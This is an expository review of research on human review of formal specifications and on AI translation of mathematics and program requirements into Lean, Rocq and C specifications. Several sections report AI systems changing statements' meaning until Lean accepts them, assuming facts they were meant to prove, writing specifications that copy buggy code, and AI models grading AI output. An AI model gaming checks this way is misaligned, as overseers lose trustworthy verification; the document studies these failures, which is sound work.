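Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people check specifications better if they have to do something with the material while learning, which teachers often find helps students. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The only answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would score 50%. The specifications were longer this time, with 43 to 97 symbols.

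One group simply answered. Before answering "valid", the other two groups had to draw three plans that satisfied the specification and won, and before answering "invalid", one plan that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any plan that didn't satisfy the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
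| Plans without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Plans with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent, but the three groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. From the published figures, the true advantage of plans with feedback over answers alone could plausibly be from −6 to +16 points.

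Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Part of the increase from the earlier 45% is due to guessing being easier. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the first group of participants scored about 18% and the second about 30%. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised the average.

The plans show why drawing them may not have helped much. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it. They understood the conditions well enough to find three winning plans, and then concluded that no losing plan existed. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

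Hurley and colleagues found no approval bias. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the number of possible answers, so it isn't clear which difference explains their different results.

### Reading a formula and writing one

Both games required people to read a formula and then work out what it allowed, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied reading and writing more directly. They asked students on an applied logic course, and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

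| Participants | Wrong answers, formula into English | Wrong answers, English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

When reading, about half of the 2021 students and most of the 2022 students mistook the operator U for the weaker "until", in which the second event need never happen. When writing, people most often left out "always" (G). Someone who writes *alarm* → F *call* instead of G(*alarm* → F *call*) has made a rule that covers only the first step, so the software can ignore every later alarm.

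Some of the writing errors came from ambiguous English. The sentence "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that a blue light is on now or later, but several students wrote a formula that also required the light to be off at first. Greenman and colleagues labelled 18 answers from the 2021 students as correct under an unintended reading of the question.

The reading scores suggest that people with some training can usually say what a short formula means. The scores may overstate this ability, because a student can turn *Red* U *Green* into "Red is on until Green is on" without knowing what U requires. Checking a formula also requires searching for unwanted cases that it allows, and in the capture-the-flag game this seems to have been the harder part. Kuhn's participants did well at reading Attempto, but they didn't have to search for such cases because they compared each statement with a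 single diagram.

Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether given traces satisfied given formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that people did better than in capture the flag. All three groups did well on traces that satisfied the formula, but one group was not significantly more often right than wrong on traces that broke it.

Earlier experiments used Z, a specification language based on set theory. In the 1990s, as Siu and colleagues recount, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot found that computer scientists trained in Z often used the shortcuts people use in everyday language. One shortcut, called matching bias, is to treat a case as relevant because it involves things named in the rule. Suppose a manager wants to check in a log that every alarm led to a call. She needs to look at the alarms, and at the periods without a call in case an alarm sounded then.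 Matching bias would lead her to look at the calls instead of the periods without one, because calls are named in the rule, even though a call can't break it.

Formulas about familiar things made this worse, because participants reasoned from what they knew about them instead of from the formula. This is a concern for specifications that use names like *nurse* and *alarm*. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

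Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results in 2014. Students on a course in specification and verification were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues point out that the highest score was for recognising symbols, which requires little more than memory.

### Programmers and machine-written conditions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 people could judge Python assertions written by a language model. All of them could read Python, and about two-thirds were professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

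One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. A participant might see this assertion, where `ret` is the result and `l1` and `l2` are the two lists:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The assertion is wrong, though it looks reasonable. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both copies of 1 from the first list and compares [1] with [1, 1], so it rejects a correct result. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

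Across all 26 functions in the experiment, participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter no better than guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and experience didn't predict accuracy.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions and 100 of them are wrong. At these rates, reviewers would accept 51 of the wrong assertions. They would also accept 666 of the 900 correct ones but reject the other 234. Of the 717 accepted assertions, 7% would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. The review has some value, but the reviewers' approval doesn't guarantee that an assertion is correct.

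The bias towards approval didn't hold for every function. For a function about matching brackets, 82% of participants spotted the incorrect assertion, but only 18% recognised the correct one. Each assertion received only about 14 judgements, so the percentages for single items are rough. The overall gap surprised Kaufman and colleagues, who had designed the experiment to study whether explanations help. The experiment is worth repeating with newer models, since the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

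English explanations made no overall difference to accuracy. When an explanation left out part of the condition, participants judged less accurately than with an exact explanation, and felt more confident than participants who had no explanation. People who caught an incorrect assertion spent about 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed it. In a smaller follow-up study in which ten people thought aloud, participants who relied partly on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

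### Better results, and what they measure

Other studies had more favourable results. *ViSpec* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) presents a graphical tool in which users choose an operator such as "always", fill in time limits and arrange blocks on a timeline. The tool then writes the formula in metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic. Twenty students with little or no experience of specifications watched a 90-second tutorial and then turned ten English sentences about cars into formulas. Experts graded the formulas from 1 to 5. The students averaged 4.43, and ten people from industry who had worked with requirements averaged 4.76.

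Those grades are impressive for people with so little preparation. But a 4 was for an inaccurate formula that automated tools could help to fix, so the grades don't mean that nearly all the formulas were correct. No group worked without the tool, so the experiment didn't measure how much it helped. The students were also translating very precise requirements that somebody else had written, such as "In the first 40 seconds, vehicle speed should always be less than 160." They didn't have to decide what they wanted or find out what a finished formula had left out.

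The hardest sentence required the car to go over a certain speed at some point "and then" the engine speed to stay high. Another sentence required the engine speed to stay high *if* the car went over that speed. A car that never goes over that speed satisfies the "if" sentence but violates the other. Hoxha and colleagues found no relation between the time users spent on a part of a task and whether they got it right, and took this as a sign that users might not have noticed their mistakes.

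A more recent study, *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses language models to write formal specifications for C programs and asks people how good they think the specifications are. Seventeen graduate students, all trained in the specification language, saw 14 functions with specifications from five sources and rated each specification from 1 to 5. They weren't told which source was which.

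| Source | Helps the reader understand the program | Captures what the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| Reference specifications | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The ratings for SpecSyn, SpecGen and the reference specifications did not differ significantly. The students could tell weak specifications from strong ones, since they rated AutoSpec's specifications near the bottom of the scale. Similarly, participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study rated correct assertions as more complete than incorrect ones, even though they often failed to identify the incorrect ones.

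A rating measures how clear a specification seems to the reader, and a specification can seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it. A nurse might give the Attempto sentence "A nurse answers every alarm" full marks for clarity and still misunderstand it. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask a question that has a right answer, such as whether a given plan satisfies the specification. Where researchers collected both kinds of evidence, the two often didn't match. People preferred the text format in the capture-the-flag experiment but were no more accurate with it, and incomplete explanations made programmers more confident.

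The study by Ma and colleagues is good evidence that trained readers find specifications like SpecSyn's helpful, but it didn't measure how many false ones they would approve. The study included no questions with right answers, and the students had little opportunity to miss an error because SpecSyn keeps only statements that another program has proved to be true of the code.

### From small games to real reviews

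Checking a real specification would probably be harder than checking one for these games. Real specifications are longer, and a hospital is much more complicated than a grid with one flag. The games' rules also defined exactly what counted as winning, whereas a real user may not have put her intention into words.

Other differences suggest that engineers would do better than the participants. In the 2024 experiment, people who answered without drawing plans spent about two minutes on each case, while engineers can spend days on an important specification and discuss it with colleagues. They can also use a program to search for a plan that satisfies the formula but loses, and it would find the one in the made-up item almost immediately. Siu and colleagues gave participants a small financial reason to be careful by paying 67 cents for each correct answer and a bonus for the best scores, but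 an engineer whose mistake could injure someone has a much stronger reason.

The experiments also included few experts. Thirteen people in the first capture-the-flag study and seven in the second said they were familiar with formal methods, and Siu and colleagues note that such experts don't usually practise checking specifications by hand. Even experts can miss mistakes. Greenman and colleagues began their research after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a talk, and neither he nor most of his audience, who knew something about the subject, noticed it.

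There is some direct evidence that careful review can work. *AuXSpec* (2026), which presents a system that turns descriptions of programs into formal specifications, reports a human review of 300 test problems. The review was the only check that caught nine of the 14 specification errors found. In each of those nine cases, two versions of the specification had already been proved to agree, but both were wrong. The proof couldn't reveal this because it didn't compare either version with what the program was supposed to do. The 14 errors don't include any that everyone missed, so the share of all errors that the reviewers caught is unknown.

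The experiments are therefore strong evidence against assuming that a person who has seen and approved a formula would have noticed any errors in it. They are much weaker evidence about a skilled team with good tools. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who know the subject of the specification well. A hospital manager, for example, has no more training in logic than most of the players had, but she knows that a nurse who is at home asleep can't answer an alarm.

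## When a machine writes the specification

If that manager asks a language model to write the formula for her, she may be the first person to read it. Mathematicians already face this situation, because AI systems now translate theorems, papers and whole textbooks into formal languages, a process called autoformalization. Mathematics is a good place to find out how often these translations are faithful, that is, how often they mean the same as the original. Mathematicians mostly agree on what a theorem means, and a proof assistant can check the proof.

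### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean, the proof assistant used in most of this research, takes a statement and a proof, both written in its own formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step of the proof follows by the rules of logic. Code "compiles" if Lean accepts it without errors. Users can write `sorry` in place of a proof, but Lean then checks only that the statement is well formed, so a statement that compiles this way may be false.

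If people chose the statement in advance, a complete Lean proof with no `sorry` and no extra axioms is very strong evidence that the statement is true. But if a machine also wrote the statement, Lean cannot check whether it expresses what anybody meant.

Take the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends. Here are three ways to formalize the theorem for a set K and a function f.

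| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | K is compact and nonempty, f is continuous on K | ∃x∈K ∀y∈K f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes |
| "Nonempty" missing | K is compact, f is continuous on K | ∃x∈K ∀y∈K f(y) ≤ f(x) | no |
| Quantifiers inverted | K is compact and nonempty, f is continuous on K | ∀y∈K ∃x∈K f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes, trivially |

The second version is false because the empty set is compact but has no point at which f reaches a maximum. The English sentence leaves out "nonempty" because every reader assumes it. This mistake is fairly easy to find, since nobody can complete the proof and someone will probably ask why.

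The third version is more dangerous. It requires only that for each point y there is some point x where f(x) is at least f(y). Since x can be y itself, the proof takes one line and uses neither compactness nor continuity. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but it satisfies the inverted conclusion. The two readings of the alarm sentence differ by the same change in the order of quantifiers. Lean would accept the proof, and a system rewarded for producing something provable would find this version easier to prove than the right one.

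In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) classify translation mistakes into four kinds, which include dropped assumptions and swapped quantifiers. These four kinds covered 94% of the unfaithful translations that people found in a sample of 400 machine-written ones. Mohammad and Sheikh also report that, in a larger collection with known mistakes, checking only whether the statement was well formed caught 41.2% of them. That figure is puzzling, because they define all four kinds as mistakes that leave the statement well formed.

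### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean. In the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked people not to get excited yet. He wanted someone who knew Erdős's problems to check the formal statement, which he suspected had a fault, and to confirm that nobody had already published a solution.

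Bloom replied the same day that the statement and the proof were both correct for a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Erdős had posed a harder version in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and an easier one in two fairly obscure problem collections he published alone in 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier version, and its proof appeared to leave the harder one open. Bloom compared the easier version to a competition problem and doubted that many people had ever thought seriously about it.

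He also wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly, but called this "pure speculation". As evidence against it, he mentioned that the 1996 paper doesn't note that the easier version has a short solution, which weakly suggests that its authors had overlooked it.

If Erdős did make a slip, it was in the 1997 source text, and someone who compared the Lean statement with that text symbol by symbol would have found that they matched. Only someone who also knew the 1996 paper could have noticed the problem. The hospital would be in the same position if its formula matched a memo exactly but the memo's writer had left out the charge nurse.

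Joseph Myers, another participant, pointed out that the literal statement of an open problem is sometimes much easier to prove or disprove than the intended one. A system that works through hundreds of formal statements will tend to succeed first on those that someone accidentally made too easy, so its early successes need more checking than the average statement.

More advanced topics leave more room for error, because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, may not contain the necessary definitions. Buzzard's example was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. At that time Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Anyone stating the conjecture in Lean would have had to define both first, and a mistake in either definition would have changed what the statement meant.

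### The Navier–Stokes proof

People often want to know both whether a theorem is true and whether the explanation they have read is right. A formal proof may settle only the first. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned a proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

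They argue that something similar happened on a much larger scale with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems, announced in 2000, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that blow-up can happen. The proof consisted of a paper in English and a Lean version, which the code repository described as a formalization of the paper's results.

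Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. The first is in a lemma about functions on a square whose opposite edges count as the same line. Given a function F, the proof has to show that there is another function whose slope in one fixed direction equals F everywhere, and limit how large its derivatives can get. To bound those derivatives up to order m, the paper uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean code uses them up to order m + 5.

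The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it uses a different series. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, and recovering the solution can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor proportional to 1 + |k|. With four extra derivatives of F controlled, the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³ after the magnification. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a series with the fourth power instead of the third, which requires one more derivative.

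The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more information about F. The difference may not matter for the final theorem, since F has derivatives of every order. But it means Lean hasn't checked the bound printed in the paper.

The second mismatch is in the part of the proof showing that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds one effect of the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and not just almost every moment. At one step, the paper cites a published theorem, while the Lean code uses an easier result and an additional derivative instead.

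Finding such mismatches by hand was slow, but GPT-6 Astra reported both within about three minutes when asked about the relevant passages. Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are others.

They explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's English proof is correct. OpenAI responded, as paraphrased in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This would explain the mismatches, but it would also mean that the Lean proof doesn't support the steps in the English proof that differ from it. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem.

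The Lean code still proves its own final theorem. People have to check that this theorem and the definitions it depends on correctly express the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a much smaller task than following the whole proof. If the theorem and definitions do express it correctly, blow-up happens, even if the paper contains a mistake. Mathematicians who want to understand why it happens have to rely on the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues reasonably ask for ordinary peer review before anyone trusts it.

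A system that turns an informal proof into Lean typically writes an attempt, runs Lean, and revises the attempt until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the result with the original argument. If the original contains a mistake, the system can finish only by finding a different proof.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Their claim depends on an imaginary textbook that contains a long list of equations.

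Each equation in the list involves a number n and some unknowns, all of them natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The textbook takes one equation and defines N as the smallest n for which that equation has no solution. It then defines r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. The equation 2x = n has a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so N is 1 and r is 1/2. The equation x + y = n always has a solution, such as x = n and y = 0, so N doesn't exist and the remark refers to an undefined number.

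Lean might not report an error. Its standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean then confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation and say that a faithful translator should have refused to translate the passage.

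To refuse in the right cases, the translator has to determine whether N exists. The theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for every equation with at least nine unknowns, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The proof uses a known result that, for any computer program, one can construct such an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

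The imaginary device could test the inputs one at a time, which will eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program stops on every input, the search never ends, so the translator can never determine that N doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues obtain harder and harder problems, with no upper limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N.

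The mathematics looks sound, but it depends on a demanding standard for the translator. For every equation in an infinite list, the translator must either give a faithful translation or correctly state that none exists, without ever abstaining. Human mathematicians couldn't meet this standard either, but that doesn't mean they can't translate a theorem.

The result implies that any translator must fail somewhere in the list, but it doesn't establish how often translators fail on the texts that people actually write. The halting problem is unsolvable in general, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. In ordinary textbooks, authors usually show that a number exists before using it.

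The word "ambiguity" may mislead here too, because the imaginary passage has a single parse and no word with two meanings. The uncertainty is about whether a presupposition is true. A translator who doesn't know whether N exists could make the presupposition explicit by writing "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", and many mathematicians would probably accept this slight change to the text. The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which concern different bounds and different arguments, so the error rate of real translators has to be measured.

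### How often translations of mathematics are wrong

The most careful measurement is by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

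Their own system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could request drafts from another model, look up definitions and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% were both valid and acceptable to the judges. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and by majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert checked 70 accepted translations and found 3 wrong. If that rate holds for all the accepted translations, about 60 of the 198 that compiled, or 30%, did not match the textbook's meaning.

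One of the errors was in translating a textbook statement that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. When a matrix has no inverse, Mathlib uses the zero matrix as a stand-in. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the Lean version, but it doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. A reader who takes the inverse symbol in its usual sense won't see the mistake. One of the three reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10, and another gave it 2.

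Another error is in the Lean version of a textbook theorem that gives two conditions under which a function has a logarithm. One condition is about every loop in the function's domain. The Lean version of that condition leaves out the loop, so the condition always holds, and only the other one has any effect.

Lean's error messages helped the agent and also caused many of its mistakes.

| Tools available to GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
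|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages, search and drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

With the error messages alone, 149 more translations compiled, but only 82 more were accepted. Error messages show what Lean rejects, and one way to remove an error is to change what the statement means. In the hospital, an engineer might similarly keep editing a rule until the software stops reporting an error.

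Newer models seem to do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each with a single attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's statements, compared with 21% of its own under the same conditions. These percentages are one model's verdicts and don't directly measure faithfulness. The textbooks are also public, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

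The true rates could be well above 83%. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that had compiled, but two other AI models reviewed those 54 and classified only 4 as real errors. One reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, was judging some of its own work, and this review had missed about one in six errors in earlier translations. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, Lean proved that a translation GPT-5.2 had rejected was equivalent to one it had accepted for the same statement.

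A judge becomes less useful as the translator improves. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and misses 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so most of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones. Somebody who checks the rejections will then find mostly false alarms and may stop checking them.

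Translating a whole research paper is harder than translating separate statements, because the definitions and results have to fit together. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had a group of AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimization, including the proofs. All 20 projects compiled with no `sorry`. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, so that two of them examined each paper, and judged 473 of 494 items faithful. The 21 unfaithful items were spread over 7 of the 20 papers. (The separate counts for each paper add up to 24 out of 497, which hardly changes the rate.)

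About 4% of the statements were unfaithful, but 35% of the papers contained at least one. In the worst paper, 6 of the 24 statements were unfaithful. These errors remained even though the system included an AI agent to compare each statement with its source. After that check, the system could still change a statement if repeated attempts at a proof had failed and the agents decided that an assumption was missing. Adding an assumption is sometimes right, as with "nonempty", but in one example Bai and colleagues found that the system had assumed key facts that it was supposed to prove.

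Developers' own figures can be far too favourable when people haven't checked them. Meta announced in 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 declarations. For one book, it claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues recount that a Lean user who examined it could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI models.

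### Specifications for software

A program specification can be wrong in the same ways as a translated theorem, and it's harder to test. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write specifications in the language of Rocq, another proof assistant, for 164 small programming tasks. One task is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others in place. A specification that only requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input would accept every correct answer but also many wrong ones.

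They therefore tested each specification against examples. A language model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted each correct output, and the specification failed if the model could prove that it accepted a wrong one. The best of the six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 28% of the tasks. For comparison, specifications that human experts had written and reviewed for the same tasks passed the tests on correct outputs only 30.5% of the time when the same model wrote the proofs. Most of the human-written specifications that failed probably did so because the model couldn't find a proof, so the 28% partly measures how well the model proves things. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

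These tasks came with correct programs, but people usually write a specification to find out whether a program is correct. Suppose the hospital wants to count the calls that took more than 60 seconds, and the programmer has mistakenly included calls that took exactly 60. A language model reads the request and the faulty code and writes a specification. A verifier then checks the code against the specification.

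| Result required by the specification | Verification | Type of specification |
|---|---|---|
| The number of delays above 60 seconds | fails, which exposes the bug | correct |
| The number of delays of 60 seconds or more | passes | misled by the code |
| Any number that is zero or more | passes | too weak |

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, without telling the models that the code was wrong. They then used test cases to help sort the specifications into types.

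| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Fails verification, but doesn't match the request | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled by the code | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the programs. The true share may be higher, especially for GPT-5.5, because the tests couldn't classify some of its complicated specifications, and some of those may have been correct. The classifications agreed only moderately well with people's judgments. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they may do better in normal use.

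The most harmful outcome, a faulty program passing verification, was less common. It happened with 4% to 9% of the faulty programs, depending on the model, and the hospital would then have had a proof that its faulty program was correct. Some of these specifications were too weak, but more of them described what the code did instead of what the user asked for. For GPT-5.5, the numbers were 6 and 27. A stronger model apparently writes fewer empty specifications, but it can still base them on the code instead of the request.

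A failed verification isn't good evidence of a bug either. More than 100 of each model's specifications failed because they didn't match the request. A developer who investigated would find a mistake in the specification and might conclude that the code was fine.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models 500 correct programs, and the results show why it is risky to choose specifications by whether they pass verification. Specifications written from the code alone passed 22.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% when the models also saw the request in English. In one task, a pattern starts as a single cell and grows at each stage by adding every neighbouring cell, and the program has to count the cells at stage n. The code used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on, and a specification that repeated this formula passed. When GPT-5.5 also saw the English request, it wrote a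 specification that described how the pattern grows from one stage to the next. This was closer to the request, but the verifier couldn't prove that it led to the same formula.

A specification that copies the code is the easiest to verify and the least able to reveal a bug. SpecSyn keeps only statements proved true of the code, so it would discard the correct specification of the hospital's faulty program and keep the other two.

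## Ways for people to check a machine-written specification

Some of the most promising ways to check a machine-written specification involve asking people about behaviour instead of logic, because a hospital manager who can't read a formula can still say whether a particular night on the ward went as she wanted.

### Nights that separate two formulas

Suppose a language model writes one formula for each reading of the alarm sentence, with two nurses and a limit of 60 seconds:

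Any nurse: G(*alarm* → F[0,60](*callAnna* ∨ *callBen*))

Same nurse: G(*alarm* → F[0,60] *callAnna*) ∨ G(*alarm* → F[0,60] *callBen*)

A program can search for a distinguishing trace, a sequence of events that satisfies one formula and breaks the other. It might find this night:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | alarm |
| 20 seconds | call to Anna |
| 300 seconds | alarm |
| 320 seconds | call to Ben |

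Both alarms get a call in time, so the night satisfies the any-nurse formula. It violates the same-nurse formula, because Anna gets no call after the second alarm and Ben gets none within 60 seconds of the first. The manager says whether the night was acceptable, and her answer eliminates one of the formulas.

Sometimes the search finds no night that separates two formulas. Without the time limits, Ben's call at 320 seconds also counts as a response to the first alarm, so that night no longer separates these two, and no other night does either. If the alarms eventually stop, any nurse called after the last one has been called after all of them. If they never stop, the software has to keep calling at least one of the two nurses forever, so every alarm is followed by a call to that nurse. The untimed formulas are therefore equivalent, although they look like translations of two different readings,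 and the search would alert an engineer who had written them to capture the difference.

The method can choose only among the candidates it has. If Anna is the charge nurse and has to hear about every alarm, the manager will reject the night in the table, which leaves the same-nurse formula. But that formula also allows Ben to get all the calls and Anna none. Unless some candidate requires the calls to go to Anna in particular, asking the manager about such a night would not help the program choose.

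*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system built around distinguishing traces. A language model splits a requirement into phrases and translates each phrase into several candidates in a structured English whose templates convert to temporal logic by fixed rules. The template "upon alarm" requires a response when the alarm starts, while "whenever alarm" requires one at every step where the alarm is sounding. After the user confirms that the phrases leave nothing out, ARTEMIS shows her traces on which the candidates differ. For example, a trace in which an alarm sounds for three steps and the software calls a nurse only at the first satisfies "upon alarm" but violates "whenever alarm".

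An earlier system compared candidates in pairs, so it could need *n* − 1 questions to choose among *n* candidates. ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about half the remaining candidates allow, so either answer eliminates about half. In one example with nine candidates, it needed three questions where the earlier system could have needed eight.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements, including some for a ventilator and an autopilot. They counted a method as successful on a requirement if at least one of ten candidates matched a formula that experts found plausible. By that measure, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best rival method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times as accurate with GPT-4.1. The earlier system needed only 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS on average, though up to 10.83 times as many. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, compared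 with 93 for the earlier system.

The researchers describe the drop in traces as a reduction in manual effort, but they simulated the user. The simulated user accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so the answers contained no mistakes. A real user who judged each trace correctly 90% of the time would have only about a 31% chance of getting 11 in a row right. Fewer questions give users fewer opportunities to make a mistake, but ARTEMIS still needs a test with people.

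The simulation was also easier than real use because the researchers always added an expert's formula to the candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the language model hadn't produced a plausible formula in up to 1,000 attempts. Without the expert's formula, a user in those cases could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula.

### Tests as questions

Programmers can ask similar questions using inputs and outputs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears twice. A system called TiCoder has a language model write several programs and tests, then picks tests on which the programs give different results. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each proposed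 result, and TiCoder discards the programs that fail the tests the user approved.

Lahiri reports that Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 professional developers. The developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort when using it. Lahiri co-wrote the study, which was small and used benchmark problems. But it measured whether people made the right decision, which is better evidence than a rating of how clear something seems.

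One of Lahiri's examples suggests why the gain might be so large. For a function that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder's users decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Repeated elements were also the problem in the assertion about `common` that only 10% of Kaufman and colleagues' participants recognised as wrong. TiCoder gives its users a list with repeats, but those participants had to think of one themselves, a step people tend to skip when they have an approval bias.

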